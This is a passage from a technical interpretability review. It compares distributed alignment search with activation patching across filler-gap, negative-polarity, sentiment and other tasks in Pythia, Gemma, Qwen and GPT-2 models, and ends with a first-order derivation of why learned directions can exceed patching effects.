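Transfer also depended on whether the filler was a person ("who", "the boy") or a thing ("what", "the chair"), a difference that Boguraev and colleagues varied but standard accounts of the grammar ignore. In their regression, the average log odds ratio at the verb was about 11.2 when training and test sentences had the same type of filler and about 6.9 when the types differed. Whether training included the tested construction made little difference there (about 9.3 against 8.8, not significant). Changing the type of filler therefore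 reduced transfer more than changing the construction. Part of the loss may occur because the answer "him" becomes "it" when the filler is a thing, and the direction was trained to make "him" less likely.

Directions trained on a single common construction tended to transfer to rarer ones. Those trained on relative clauses, the most frequent construction, were an exception and transferred poorly. Directions also transferred poorly across clause boundaries. Those trained on "I know who the man liked" lost most of their effect at the first verb of "I know who the nurse said that the man liked" and recovered it only gradually towards the last verb. If the constructions share a common rule, it is therefore less uniform than the textbook rule.

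### Taking the maximum over layers

For these comparisons, Boguraev and colleagues scored each position in the sentence by the highest average log odds ratio it reached in any layer, reasoning that this value marks where DAS localises the feature best. The score is sensible for testing whether transfer happens at all, but it doesn't show which layer matters.

Suppose a direction trained at layer 6 scores 8 on embedded questions and 1 on clefts, and one trained at layer 20 scores 1 on embedded questions and 8 on clefts. The maximum for each construction is 8, so their ratio is 1, which looks like perfect transfer even though neither direction works well on both. The published heat maps show every layer and make such an extreme case unlikely, but the statistical tests and the analysis of which constructions transfer to which use only the maximum.

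In a follow-up, *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) used the same summary on a much smaller model with 12 layers, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. Directions trained and tested on direct questions reached an average maximum of 10.56, compared with 9.79 for topicalisation. Transfer gave 7.82 from topicalisation to questions and 6.21 from questions to topicalisation. This again suggests a partly shared representation, though here the rare construction transferred better to the common one, the opposite of what they had expected from the frequencies in the larger models. The difference disappeared with further training. None of these numbers shows whether the same layer was best for both questions and topicalisation.

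Both studies intervene only on the residual stream, so even a complete layer-by-layer map would not show which components produce the vectors there. Kumon and Yanaka point out that different attention heads or MLP blocks could produce similar vectors. Two constructions might then share a direction without sharing the components that write it.

### The same constructions with patching

Kumon and Yanaka used the same seven constructions to find those components. They mainly use activation patching, which they apply to the residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, and single heads. They then run rank-one DAS on the same sites. They study Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B and Gemma 3 1B and 12B, though most of the detailed results, including the comparison with DAS, are for Pythia 1B. That model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, with eight attention heads in each.

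They also tested eight contexts that license negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever". They used a control task about capital cities ("Paris is the capital of") to check whether a pattern is specific to grammar. This task requires the model to carry a fact about the world over a similar distance.

The data come from a generator with a vocabulary of 4,275 words. For each construction there are three sets of pairs:

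| Set | Pairs | After swapping base and source | Words and template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 | 400 | first vocabulary, first template |
| In-distribution test | 50 | 100 | first vocabulary, first template, new sentences |
| Out-of-distribution test | 50 | 100 | second vocabulary, second template |

The two vocabularies have no words in common. Kumon and Yanaka also use several different answer words, since DAS might otherwise learn to produce one particular pronoun. They consider the earlier test with people and things too easy because some of its answer words appeared in both training and testing.

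The DAS runs used the settings that Arora and colleagues had tuned, with 100 updates on batches of four pairs. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower, and runs of 50 and 200 updates, produced largely the same trends, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the results.

This study uses "in-distribution" in an unusual sense. Following Boguraev and colleagues, the researchers trained each direction on all the constructions but one and tested it on the one left out. For the in-distribution score on "The man knows who the teacher liked", the direction was trained on the same vocabulary but not on that construction. The out-of-distribution test also uses new words and a new template. Neither score measures how well DAS would do on a construction it was trained on.

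Leaving the tested construction out of the training set makes the comparison harder for DAS than for patching, which copies the activation from the matching source sentence and doesn't use the other constructions. How much harder depends on the construction. When embedded questions with "know" are left out, those with "wonder" stay in the training set, and a sentence like "The boy wondered who the doctor admired" has the same structure as the "know" sentences and nearly the same answers. The published heat maps in the main comparison are for the "know" sentences, so DAS was tested there on sentences very similar to some of its training sentences.

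### Three heads in the middle layers

In Pythia 1B, activation patching identifies a few important heads at the last token, chiefly heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, which Kumon and Yanaka write as 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. The same three heads stand out across the filler-gap constructions, but the control task with capitals has a different pattern. The location of 7.5 and 7.6 fits the steep rise in the residual stream's score around layer 7.

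From the full set of maps, they infer that MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler at its own position and encode its grammatical role, heads in the middle layers carry this information to the verb, and MLP blocks in the later layers turn it into a prediction. In this account, the late layers act after the model has already moved the information about the filler.

They also patched 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, because templates can produce patterns that ordinary text doesn't have. These sentences came from the same web corpus as the counts in the first table. The same three heads scored highly, and the residual-stream map looked the same. Twenty sentences of one type are a small sample, but they make it unlikely that the heads matter only for the templates.

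A similar pattern appears in the larger models, but the contributing heads and the rise in the residual stream come earlier in those with more layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers but different activation widths, have similar maps. Gemma 3 also processes the constructions through a shared set of components.

In training checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the residual-stream scores for embedded questions with "know" were close to their final values after 4,000 steps. The scores for pseudo-clefts were not yet that close after 10,000 steps. This order fits the counts in the first table, where embedded questions are about 50 times as common as pseudo-clefts. It also agrees with the DAS finding that frequency affects how a model learns these constructions, though the two studies measure different things.

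Patching found no such common pattern for negative polarity items. With "no", as in "No patient", some of the attention outputs that matter are in earlier layers, and the residual stream's score also rises earlier. For conditionals ("if the guest eats any") and superlatives ("the fastest kid"), different attention and MLP outputs score highest at the last token. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model has to combine grammar with the meaning of each licensing word, and that it does so differently across contexts. They did not repeat the comparison with DAS on these sentences, so the study leaves open whether DAS would have found a direction that they share.

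### Turning the heads up

A patching score measures a head's effect on one choice between two words. To see whether the three heads have a wider role, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied their outputs by a constant and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They kept only the pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens, since different lengths can distort the comparison.

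Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap patterns or left it unchanged where it was already near its ceiling. In most of the patterns that had room to improve, accuracy rose steadily as the factor increased from 0.8 to 1.5, though one pattern scored higher at 0.8 than at 1. Accuracy also improved on sentence types that were not used to find the heads, including those where the missing word is the subject and those with a longer dependency.

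Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also rose, but only in sentences where another noun comes between the subject and its verb. This suggests that the heads help with grammatical links over a distance more generally, not just with filler-gap dependencies. The evidence about other kinds of grammar is less settled. The April 2026 paper reports no noticeable improvement for negative polarity items, quantifiers and several other categories, but an earlier account in Japanese by the same two researchers, *言語モデルにおける共通統語メカニズムの分析* (九門 and 谷中, March 2026), reported improvements there in an experiment that used factors of up to 2.

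They also scaled the corresponding heads of Gemma 3 1B and tested the model on HANS, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 52.3% without scaling, 54.9% with a factor of 1.5, and 51.6% with a factor of 0.8. These changes are in the expected direction, but guessing would score about 50%, so the model is barely above chance in all three conditions.

The BLiMP result is a useful check because it uses a different intervention and a measure based on whole sentences. It supports the claim that these heads contribute to the behaviour, but it doesn't compare the two methods, since the researchers scaled only the heads that patching had found. Scaling other heads by the same factors, especially the late ones that DAS rates more highly, would have made it a stronger test of which method's results to trust.

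### Where the two maps part

The comparison with DAS gives a different result for each type of site. Kumon and Yanaka present the comparison as heat maps and describe the differences in words, but do not report a number for how closely two maps agree.

On whole attention outputs, DAS scores are lower than patching scores, even with familiar vocabulary. The gap is largest in the early and middle layers, so the late layers look relatively more important under DAS than under patching.

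DAS probably misses relevant information in the middle layers, where its scores are low. Copying the complete attention output there changes the answer, so the model's activations at those sites carry information that affects its prediction. A single direction trained on other constructions doesn't capture much of that information. One possible reason is that an attention output is the sum of eight heads' outputs, and two important heads in the same layer, like 7.5 and 7.6, may write in different directions. Another is that the same heads may write somewhat different vectors for different constructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changes both the number of dimensions and the source of the information at the same time.

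The two methods agree much better on single heads. DAS gives high scores to largely the same heads as patching does, and Kumon and Yanaka suggest that DAS may be better suited to this kind of site. DAS still has a slight bias, since it overestimates some late-layer heads relative to patching, whereas the late attention outputs only look strong next to the weak scores in the middle layers. Kumon and Yanaka suspect that the bias arises because DAS optimises the probability of the answer.

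In the residual stream, the two methods differ mainly when the test sentences use new vocabulary and templates. The patching map stays nearly the same, but DAS scores are lower than on the familiar sentences. The researchers saw the same trend in DAS scores for the other filler-gap constructions. They conclude that DAS has overfitted, meaning that the direction it finds reflects features of the training sentences as well as the grammatical dependency.

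Patching has no training data to overfit, so its stable results reflect the model more than the method. They show that Pythia 1B uses the same components for the new sentences as for the old ones. This rules out the simplest explanation for the drop in the DAS scores, that the model handles the new sentences in different components.

The direction need not be an artefact of training. The model might use the same heads for both vocabularies and still represent the filler a little differently depending on the words. Patching would not reveal this difference because it copies whatever the source run contains, but a fixed direction would lose some of its effect. The lower scores after replacing "who" with "what" in the study by Boguraev and colleagues fit this explanation at least as well as they fit overfitting. Training the direction on a much more varied set of sentences would help to decide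 between the two. The scores should recover if the original training set was too narrow, but they should stay lower if the model's representation depends on the words.

The test also changes the vocabulary and the template together, so we cannot tell which change caused the drop. A direction could depend on particular nouns and verbs, or on the arrangement of the words between filler and gap. Testing new words in the old template, and old words in the new one, would separate the two effects.

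### How far the comparison reaches

Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once. This matters little for patching, which has no random starting point, so a second run on the same pairs would give the same scores. A DAS direction depends on how training starts and on the order of the pairs, so small differences between two DAS maps may not be reliable. Desai and Nair repeated their DAS experiments with at least six random seeds, and after 100 million tokens of training, the scores for topicalisation averaged 9.79 with a standard deviation of 3.24. The spread in Pythia 1B could be smaller, but repeated runs would make the results more convincing, especially the slight overestimate in the late heads.

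The comparison of the two methods also comes from one small model. The patching results extend to models with up to 12 billion parameters, but the study does not show whether the disagreement with DAS grows or shrinks with model size. All the sentences are in English, and all but 20 come from templates. The researchers used those 20 natural sentences only for patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz later included these constructions in a larger set of tasks and models.

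Because DAS was trained on other constructions, a low score in this study could mean either that DAS cannot find the information at a site or that the direction it found does not transfer. This limits what the scores can show about DAS in general. Training on other constructions is the right design for finding a mechanism that several constructions share, since a direction that works only where it was trained is no evidence of sharing. But DAS should also be trained on embedded questions if the aim is to find out which layers handle them.

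### Two readings of one mechanism

A reader of the patching maps would conclude that Pythia 1B identifies the filler in its early layers, moves that information to the verb with a few heads in layers 7 to 9, and then uses it to make the prediction. A reader of the DAS maps would give more weight to the late layers. 九門 and 谷中 write that earlier DAS studies did so because the residual stream's score at the last token rises steeply in the late layers. They reply that this rise does not carry over to new words and that grammatical processing happens in the early and middle layers.

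The criticism applies only partly to Boguraev and colleagues. Their maps can easily be read that way, but their conclusions are about constructions and positions in the sentence, and their main results do not depend on which layer is best because they take the maximum over layers.

The residual stream accumulates contributions from earlier layers, so a map of it can make the late layers look too important under either method. The maps of attention outputs and single heads are better evidence of where the computation happens, and the two methods differ on both. DAS understates the importance of the middle layers in the attention-output map and slightly overstates that of the late layers in the single-head map.

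Both groups asked whether filler-gap constructions share a mechanism, and their results support each other. Boguraev and colleagues showed that a direction learned from some constructions can control the prediction in another, and Kumon and Yanaka showed that the same heads carry the information in all of them. Neither result implies the other. The same heads could write a different vector for each construction, and patching within a pair would not reveal this. DAS on the residual stream would not reveal whether different heads write the same vector. A model that passes both tests is more likely to have a shared mechanism than one that passes only one, although the DAS scores are a poor guide to which layers contain it.

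## Where the two methods agree and differ across tasks, and which published readings change

The filler-gap comparison covered one small model, and Kumon and Yanaka always tested DAS on a construction outside its training data. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two methods on 78 tasks in six models and trained a separate direction for every task and site, which is how most researchers use DAS. They then compared three published results against activation patching.

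### Maps of 78 tasks

The six models are GPT-2 small, SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2.5-0.5B and three sizes of Pythia, and they have between 124 million and 1 billion parameters. The tasks include CausalGym's 29 grammatical tasks and the filler-gap and negative-polarity constructions from the previous section. Other tasks test facts ("Marbella is a city in the continent of"), the choice of the right name, and the sentiment of film reviews.

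Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each sentence into regions of a single word or short phrase. They intervened on the residual stream at the last token of each region, at every second layer and at the readout. At each site they measured the effect of activation patching, then trained rank-one DAS from three random starting directions and averaged the three effects. They dropped eight maps that had too few test pairs or no clear total effect, and excluded sites before the first difference between the two sentences, where these interventions can have no effect. This left 460 maps with 18,221 sites.

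DAS has a significantly larger effect than patching at 16,489 of these sites, or 90%. The median excess there is 0.14 T, and the middle half of the values lie between 0.04 T and 0.40 T. The gap is most common on the grammatical tasks, where it appears at 94–97% of sites, depending on the source of the task. On facts, names and sentiment the figure is 53–81%. (Kumon and Yanaka's lower DAS scores on attention outputs look like the opposite result, but they measured transfer between constructions.)

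The methods agree loosely about which sites matter more. DAS effects tend to be larger where patching effects are larger, and a linear fit across all sites gives a DAS effect of about 0.22 T plus 1.46 times the patching effect. The methods agree much less about which sites don't matter. DAS has a significant positive effect at 4,452 of the 4,630 sites where patching has none. A positive DAS effect is therefore almost no evidence that the model uses a site, and only the effect's size is very informative.

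Tanyel and Ayvaz classify 4,300 of these sites as off-route, because the DAS effect there is also significantly larger than the patching effect. Most off-route effects are small, with a median of 0.04 T, and would be barely visible on a heat map shaded from 0 to T. But at roughly 430 sites, about one in ten, the effect is larger than 0.43 T, and someone with only the DAS map could easily mistake it for part of the model's mechanism.

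The upper end of the interval for patching has a median of only 0.001 T at the off-route sites and is below 0.013 T at nine in ten of them, so the lack of significance isn't simply due to noise. At 1,147 of these sites the patching effect is significantly negative.

Another possibility is that DAS has isolated one of two parts of the activation that cancel each other out. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, so the model passes on little of what DAS isolates. This reasonably addresses what a site contributes, but it doesn't show that the activation contains no opposing parts. Better evidence comes from six of CausalGym's agreement tasks, which Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt. The original pairs often change the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"), so a second feature could counteract the first. In the rebuilt tasks only the number changes, and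 DAS still exceeded patching at no fewer than 94% of the sites.

DAS can also have a smaller effect than patching. When the task is to choose the right name and there are twenty different names, the median effect of DAS with a single direction is only 0.15–0.23 T across models at the readout, where patching always gives T, because one direction cannot handle so many different answers. With 16 dimensions, the effect of DAS exceeds T on this task too.

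The previous section left open whether the disagreement depends on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three CausalGym tasks (negative polarity, filler-gap and subject-verb agreement). DAS had the larger effect at 98% of sites in both these models (1,322 of 1,352) and the small models on the same tasks (1,190 of 1,218). They describe this result without testing it statistically, because three maps per model are too few. The results show no sign that the gap closes in larger models, at least on grammatical tasks.

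### What accuracy leaves out

Many studies report interchange intervention accuracy, which measures whether the answer flips, instead of how far the log odds move. The benchmarks RAVEL and MIB rank methods such as DAS mainly by a score of this kind.

In the invented example from the first section, the log odds z start at −2 and the total effect is 6. An intervention changes the answer from "her" to a full stop if its effect is larger than 2. The table shows three imaginary sites.

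| Effect of patching | Effect of DAS | Answer after patching | Answer after DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | "her" | "her" |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | "her" | "." |
| 3 | 9 | "." | "." |

Accuracy differs between the methods only at the site in the middle row, where the gap between their effects is smallest. In the bottom row, DAS has three times the effect of patching and moves the model further than completely switching the input would, but each intervention counts as one success when accuracy is calculated.

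Some of the difference in effect shows up in accuracy averaged over many pairs. At the 16,489 sites where DAS has the larger effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz report a median accuracy of 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for patching. The difference in accuracy significantly favours DAS at 8,800 of these sites and patching at 30. At the other 7,659, nearly half of the total, accuracy alone gives no clear sign that the effects differ. At 322 sites both methods get every test pair right, so accuracy cannot show that DAS has the larger effect.

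At the readout, patching is equivalent to switching the input, so its accuracy equals the model's own. DAS scored significantly higher than that in 555 of the 1,103 combinations of task and model in which its effect exceeded T. In those 555 cases, DAS can't be a faithful copy of what the model does, because it makes the model better at the task than it really is. Accuracy can't reveal this problem when the model is already nearly perfect, because DAS has almost no room to score higher.

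### A test for one site

Tanyel and Ayvaz interpret a learned effect at a site by comparing it with the largest effect that patching can attribute to that site. They call this the route test because the sites that pass it make up the route by which the model itself carries the information.

1. Patch the whole activation at the site and record the effect.
2. Patch the site together with one other region of the same layer, and subtract the effect of patching that other region alone. If the two regions together have an effect of 0.7 T and the other region alone has 0.5 T, the site adds 0.2 T. Repeat this for every other region.
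3. Keep whichever version gives the site the largest effect, either alone or with one partner, and measure it again on new pairs. This is the patching effect in the site's best context.
4. Copy only the learned direction at the site and measure its effect on the same new pairs.
5. Repeat step 4 with frozen attention: hold all the attention weights after the site at their values from the base run. Every head then reads from the same positions, and to the same degree, as it did before the intervention. Whatever part of the effect disappears must have come from a change in those weights.
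6. Resample the test pairs to get 95% intervals for both effects, for their difference and for their ratio.

The verdict depends on the intervals. If the interval for patching lies above zero, the model uses the site, and the ratio compares the learned effect with the model's own. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, there is an excess. If patching has no significant positive effect but DAS does, and the difference between them is also significant, the site is off-route. Otherwise, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the site.

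Steps 2 and 3 give patching every reasonable chance. They also guard against a lucky choice of partner, because the partner is chosen on the training pairs and the effect is measured on the test pairs. As noted in the first section, adding a partner usually changes little. DAS still exceeds patching at 15,998 sites, even in patching's best context, and between 51% and 64% of the summed DAS effect is beyond what patching produces, depending on the model and how the effects are summed. When Tanyel and Ayvaz chose the partner on the test pairs, which can only favour patching, the count fell to 15,954.

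The test takes little compute compared with training a direction. It uses no gradients and needs at most five patched runs per test pair, plus the runs on the training pairs used to select the partner. Tanyel and Ayvaz have released a software library, OwnEffect, that runs the test on a direction or subspace from any method.

The test's results still depend on which patches are used. An effect that requires patching three regions at once, or that passes through the earlier tokens of a phrase, would not appear in the patching score, so the test could mistakenly label a site off-route. The comparison also assumes that the predicted answer is the source answer, as it is on all of these tasks. It compares only effect sizes, so a direction could match the patching effect exactly and still represent something other than the hypothesized variable.

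### Reporting a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who publishes a learned effect also report the patching effect at the same site in its best context, the ratio of the two effects, and the learned effect with frozen attention. They demonstrate this in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a film review: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The expected next word is "great", or "terrible" in the version with words such as "vile" and "hated". The template comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). Three of the sites show how much the conclusions can differ.

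| Site | DAS | Patching, best context | DAS divided by patching | DAS, frozen attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 T | 0.50 T | 0.62 | 0.30 T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 8.5 | 0.09 T |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 T | about 0 (at most 0.0004 T) | not defined | 0.006 T |

Both methods find a substantial effect at "sweet" in layer 2. The learned direction has about three fifths of the effect of patching, so there is no excess over patching to explain.

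Patching shows that by layer 10 very little of the model's answer still depends on the verb "cherished", whereas the DAS effect there would suggest that the verb still carries nearly all of the sentiment. The interval for the ratio of the DAS effect to the patching effect runs from 7.8 to 9.3, so the difference is not due to noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention, the DAS effect fell to about the size of the patching effect.

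The second "I" in layer 16 is off-route, but its effect is too small to base an account of the model on. Off-route effects can be larger. In the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", DAS has an effect of 0.49 T at the last word in layer 12, where the patching effect is not significantly above zero and is at most 0.042 T. Freezing attention removes only 12% of this DAS effect, so frozen attention can't replace the comparison with patching for detecting off-route sites.

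Across the whole review, DAS has a significantly larger effect than patching at 45 of 49 sites. The DAS map shows where adjusting one direction could change the answer, while the patching map shows the sentiment moving from the adjective and the verb to the last word. Either map may be useful, but only the patching map describes what the model does with these sentences without a trained intervention.

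### The path of negation in Pythia-1b

Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b predicts "any" or "some" as the next word. For example, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence with "The" in place of "No" needs "some". From the DAS results, they inferred that the model moves the negation to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to the main verb in the later ones.

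Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map of effects by token for all 16 layers with both methods. Patching has its largest effect at "No" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" in layers 5 to 8, and at the main verb from layer 9 onwards. These patching results confirm the path that Arora and colleagues described.

The DAS map contains the same path but also a strong effect at "No" that doesn't fit it. Up to layer 8, the strongest DAS effect in each layer remains at "No", long after the largest patching effect has moved elsewhere. From layer 6, the learned direction at "No" has an effect of 1.1–1.4 T, at least 18 times the patching effect, which is at most 0.06 T even in the context where it is largest. The "No" row also stays dark through the late layers in the published map, but Arora and colleagues did not discuss it.

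Patching is evidence against the rival account that this row would support on its own, in which the negation stays at "No" and a later position gets it directly from there. If the later layers still used the negation at "No", replacing the whole activation at that word should change the answer. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there, so nearly all of that effect depends on changes in attention that the learned direction causes.

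The test classifies the DAS effect at these sites as an excess rather than as off-route, because the patching effect at "No" is tiny but significantly above zero. The total of 4,300 off-route sites therefore understates how often a DAS effect has little to do with what the model does at a site, so readers need the ratio as well.

### CausalGym's ranking

Arora and colleagues compared seven methods and concluded that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". They did not include activation patching among the seven, but they report its scores in an appendix. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the seven methods' published scores by the patching scores. At each of the nine model sizes, the median DAS score is 2.1 to 3.1 times the patching score. DAS scores higher than patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other six methods together do so in only 112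 of 1,740.

Patching already copies the whole activation, so DAS's lead can't come from transferring more of the feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps in their six small models and found that the lead doesn't come from testing better regions of the sentence either, such as regions that contribute only in combination with another. In each layer, patching in its best context had nearly the same effect at the region where DAS scored highest as at patching's own best region. The gap between the two methods at DAS's highest-scoring regions was 1.02 to 1.08 times DAS's total lead.

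The two methods agree quite well on which regions matter. In most layers, the region with the highest DAS score also scores well under patching, although the two methods report different effect sizes there. They diverge unusually far on the negation map.

CausalGym's published results also include four tasks, those with "any" and "ever", that Pythia-14m can't do. It prefers the correct word only 48% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing, while the next larger model, Pythia-31m, gets 86% right. The average patching score rises from 0.4 in the smaller model to 2.2 in the larger one, but the average DAS score rises only from 5.4 to 5.8. A high DAS score on these tasks is therefore very weak evidence that the model has learned the rule.

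The control tasks with arbitrary answers correct for some of this. In Pythia-31m, subtracting the control scores leaves DAS with an average of 1.1 on the same four tasks, while patching stays at 2.2. Across the benchmark, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS has a higher corrected score than patching on the median task only in the two smallest models. But a control task adjusts the score for a whole task, so it can't show which sites are responsible, whereas patching provides a comparison at each site.

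The re-examination also found a programming error that affects the lower places in the ranking. Base and source sentences don't always have the same number of tokens, so a region can end at different positions in each. CausalGym's released code swaps these positions. If a region ends at token 5 of the base input and token 6 of the source input, the code reads token 6 of the base and token 5 of the source. It may then read a neighbouring word or the padding at the end. The error has no effect when the positions are the same, as in the ten negative-polarity and filler-gap tasks. On the other 19 tasks, it affects between 12% and 100% of the training pairs.

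Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and re-ran the code on those 19 tasks in the five smallest Pythia models. Difference-in-means rose from a median of 0.58–0.78 times the patching score to 0.96–0.98, and linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. The clustering and variance-based methods stayed low, at 0.12–0.36. DAS still scored higher than every other method on all 19 tasks, with a median of 1.9–3.7 times the patching score, so its first place does not depend on the error.

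The correction changes the ranking considerably. The probes and difference-in-means, two simple methods that never train on the model's output, now reproduce the effect of patching almost exactly, and only DAS has an effect well above it. DAS is still the strongest of the seven methods for changing a model's answers with a single direction. But with patching as the reference, the probes and difference-in-means give the closest estimates of how much the answer depends on a site, and DAS overestimates this by the amount its effect exceeds that of patching.

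### The sentiment direction at 109.8%

Tigges and colleagues used the film-review template to look for a single direction that represents sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, their DAS direction produced 109.8% of the effect of switching the whole review, while the direction from logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, produced 71.1%. Each figure is from the method's best layer, on reviews with adjectives that were not in the training set.

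The description of the method mentions the adjective and the verb, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found in the script behind the published table that the score comes from intervening at every position of a layer. Since patching an entire layer gives exactly 100%, a score of 109.8% would mean that patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code three times in each of seven models. The intervals in the table account for choosing the best layer, since the highest of 24 noisy scores tends to be too high.

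| Model | DAS score at the best layer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 62.1–102.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9% | 80.6–132.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8% | 91.9–271.0% |
| Pythia-1b | 84.1% | 56.3–108.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7% | 85.0–137.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9% | 81.8–160.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0% | 69.5–87.3% |

The result for Pythia-1.4b is equally consistent with the published 109.8% and with 100%. No model's interval lies entirely above 100%, and the interval for Qwen2.5-0.5B lies entirely below it. The intervals are wide because each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts.

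The result for Pythia-410m is harder to dismiss. Its three training runs gave results within half a percentage point of each other, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of prompts. The interval includes 100% only because of a correction for small samples. Without the correction, it would run from 104.8% to 262.3%. Tanyel and Ayvaz chose the method for calculating the intervals after seeing the first run of this model. A larger set of test prompts would show whether the direction has a larger effect than the whole layer in this model.

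The original code trains the direction only at the adjective and then applies it everywhere. Unlike in CausalGym, training therefore never rewarded a large effect at the site where the score was measured, which may be one reason the scores here fall on both sides of 100%.

The main claim of Tigges and colleagues, that a single direction captures most of the sentiment in these reviews, doesn't depend on a score above 100%, because the four methods they ran without training on the model's output scored between 62.7% and 73.9% in Pythia-1.4b. The comparison with DAS does change, because its extra 36 to 47 points are no longer evidence that it found a purer sentiment direction than the other methods. DAS also scored higher than logistic regression on real film reviews (47.0% against 30.8%), but this can't count as better localisation without the same comparison with patching.

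## Why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation

Patching along a learned direction copies only part of the difference between two runs, yet it usually changes the answer more than copying the whole activation. This can happen when parts of the activation have opposite effects. If one part raises the log odds by 7 and the rest lowers them by 1, copying everything raises them by 6, while copying only the first part raises them by 7. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the opposing parts need not be separate mechanisms in the model. Patching along a direction can create them by moving the activation in a way that switching the input does not.

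### The effects of the parts add up

Let **Δ** = **s** − **b** be the change in the activation at a site when the input switches from base to source. Let **w** be the gradient of the log odds z with respect to that activation, so each entry of **w** is the rate at which z changes with the corresponding entry of the activation. If an intervention changes the activation by a small vector **v**, then z changes by approximately **w**·**v**. This first-order approximation treats the rest of the network as linear.

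Activation patching moves the activation by **Δ**, so its effect is **w**·**Δ**. An intervention along a direction **a** of length 1 moves it by (**a**·**Δ**)**a**, and its effect is

(**w**·**a**)(**a**·**Δ**)

The first factor is how strongly movement along **a** affects the answer, and the second is how far changing the input moves the activation along **a**.

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions **a**₁, …, **a**ₙ, one for each dimension of the activation. The movements along them add up to **Δ**, just as coordinates add up to a vector, so

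**w**·**Δ** = (**w**·**a**₁)(**a**₁·**Δ**) + … + (**w**·**a**ₙ)(**a**ₙ·**Δ**)

The effect of patching the whole activation is the sum of the effects of patching its parts. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the combined effect of the other parts is negative, meaning they counteract it. This is true regardless of how a researcher chose the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the proofs of this and their other first-order results in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

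### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two entries. Switching the input changes only the first, so **Δ** = (1, 0), but the answer depends equally on both, so **w** = (1, 1). The table gives the rounded effects of copying the whole activation and of copying along each of four directions.

| What is copied | Movement of the activation | Effect on the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
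| The part along **Δ** | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along **w** | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| The part along (0.924, 0.383), halfway between **Δ** and **w** | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The part perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

No direction has a larger effect than the halfway one. Patching along it moves the first entry slightly less than copying the whole activation does, but it also moves the second entry, which the input does not change, by 0.354. Copying the whole activation adds the perpendicular part, which moves the second entry back by 0.354, so the two movements cancel.

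Nothing in this small network lowers the log odds when the input changes. The −0.207 comes only from how the halfway direction splits **Δ**. If the first entry stores the variable of interest, the direction (1, 0) isolates it perfectly and has an effect of 1, so the halfway direction scores higher even though it describes the variable less accurately.

If **w** is (0, 1) instead, the answer depends only on the entry that the input does not change, so patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between **Δ** and the new **w** still has an effect of 0.5. This is a simple example of an off-route site, and it has the form of the illusion that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes, where a direction combines a part that is irrelevant to the output with a dormant part.

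### One direction for many pairs

In practice, a single direction has to serve many pairs of sentences, each with its own **Δ** and **w**. A matrix M collects what matters about all of them. Its entry in row i and column j is the average over pairs of

½(wᵢΔⱼ + wⱼΔᵢ)

The mean effect of a direction is then **a**·(M**a**). For the single pair in the example, the rows of M are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0).

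The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average of **w**·**Δ** and therefore the mean effect of patching the whole activation. The largest eigenvalue is the largest mean effect that any single direction can have, and its eigenvector is that direction. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest possible mean effect, and each value in between is the mean effect of some direction. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, which add up to the trace, 1.

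Computing M takes only gradients and activations, so a researcher can find this range before training anything. The network and the sentences determine the range, and training determines where in it the learned direction's effect falls. For the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the range at the readout runs from −2.38 T to 3.40 T. Copying along the top eigenvector gives a measured effect of 3.24 T, and DAS trained with cross-entropy reaches 2.98 T.

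### Predicting the excess from one angle

When every pair in a task contrasts the same two answers, such as "great" and "terrible", the calculation becomes much simpler. The log odds are then always a difference between the same two logits. At the readout, only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain, so the gradients of all pairs lie almost exactly along one line, the readout direction. The largest possible effect then depends on a single angle θ, between the readout direction and the average change of the activation:

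largest effect ÷ patching effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the two-dimensional example θ is 45°, which gives 1.207 again.

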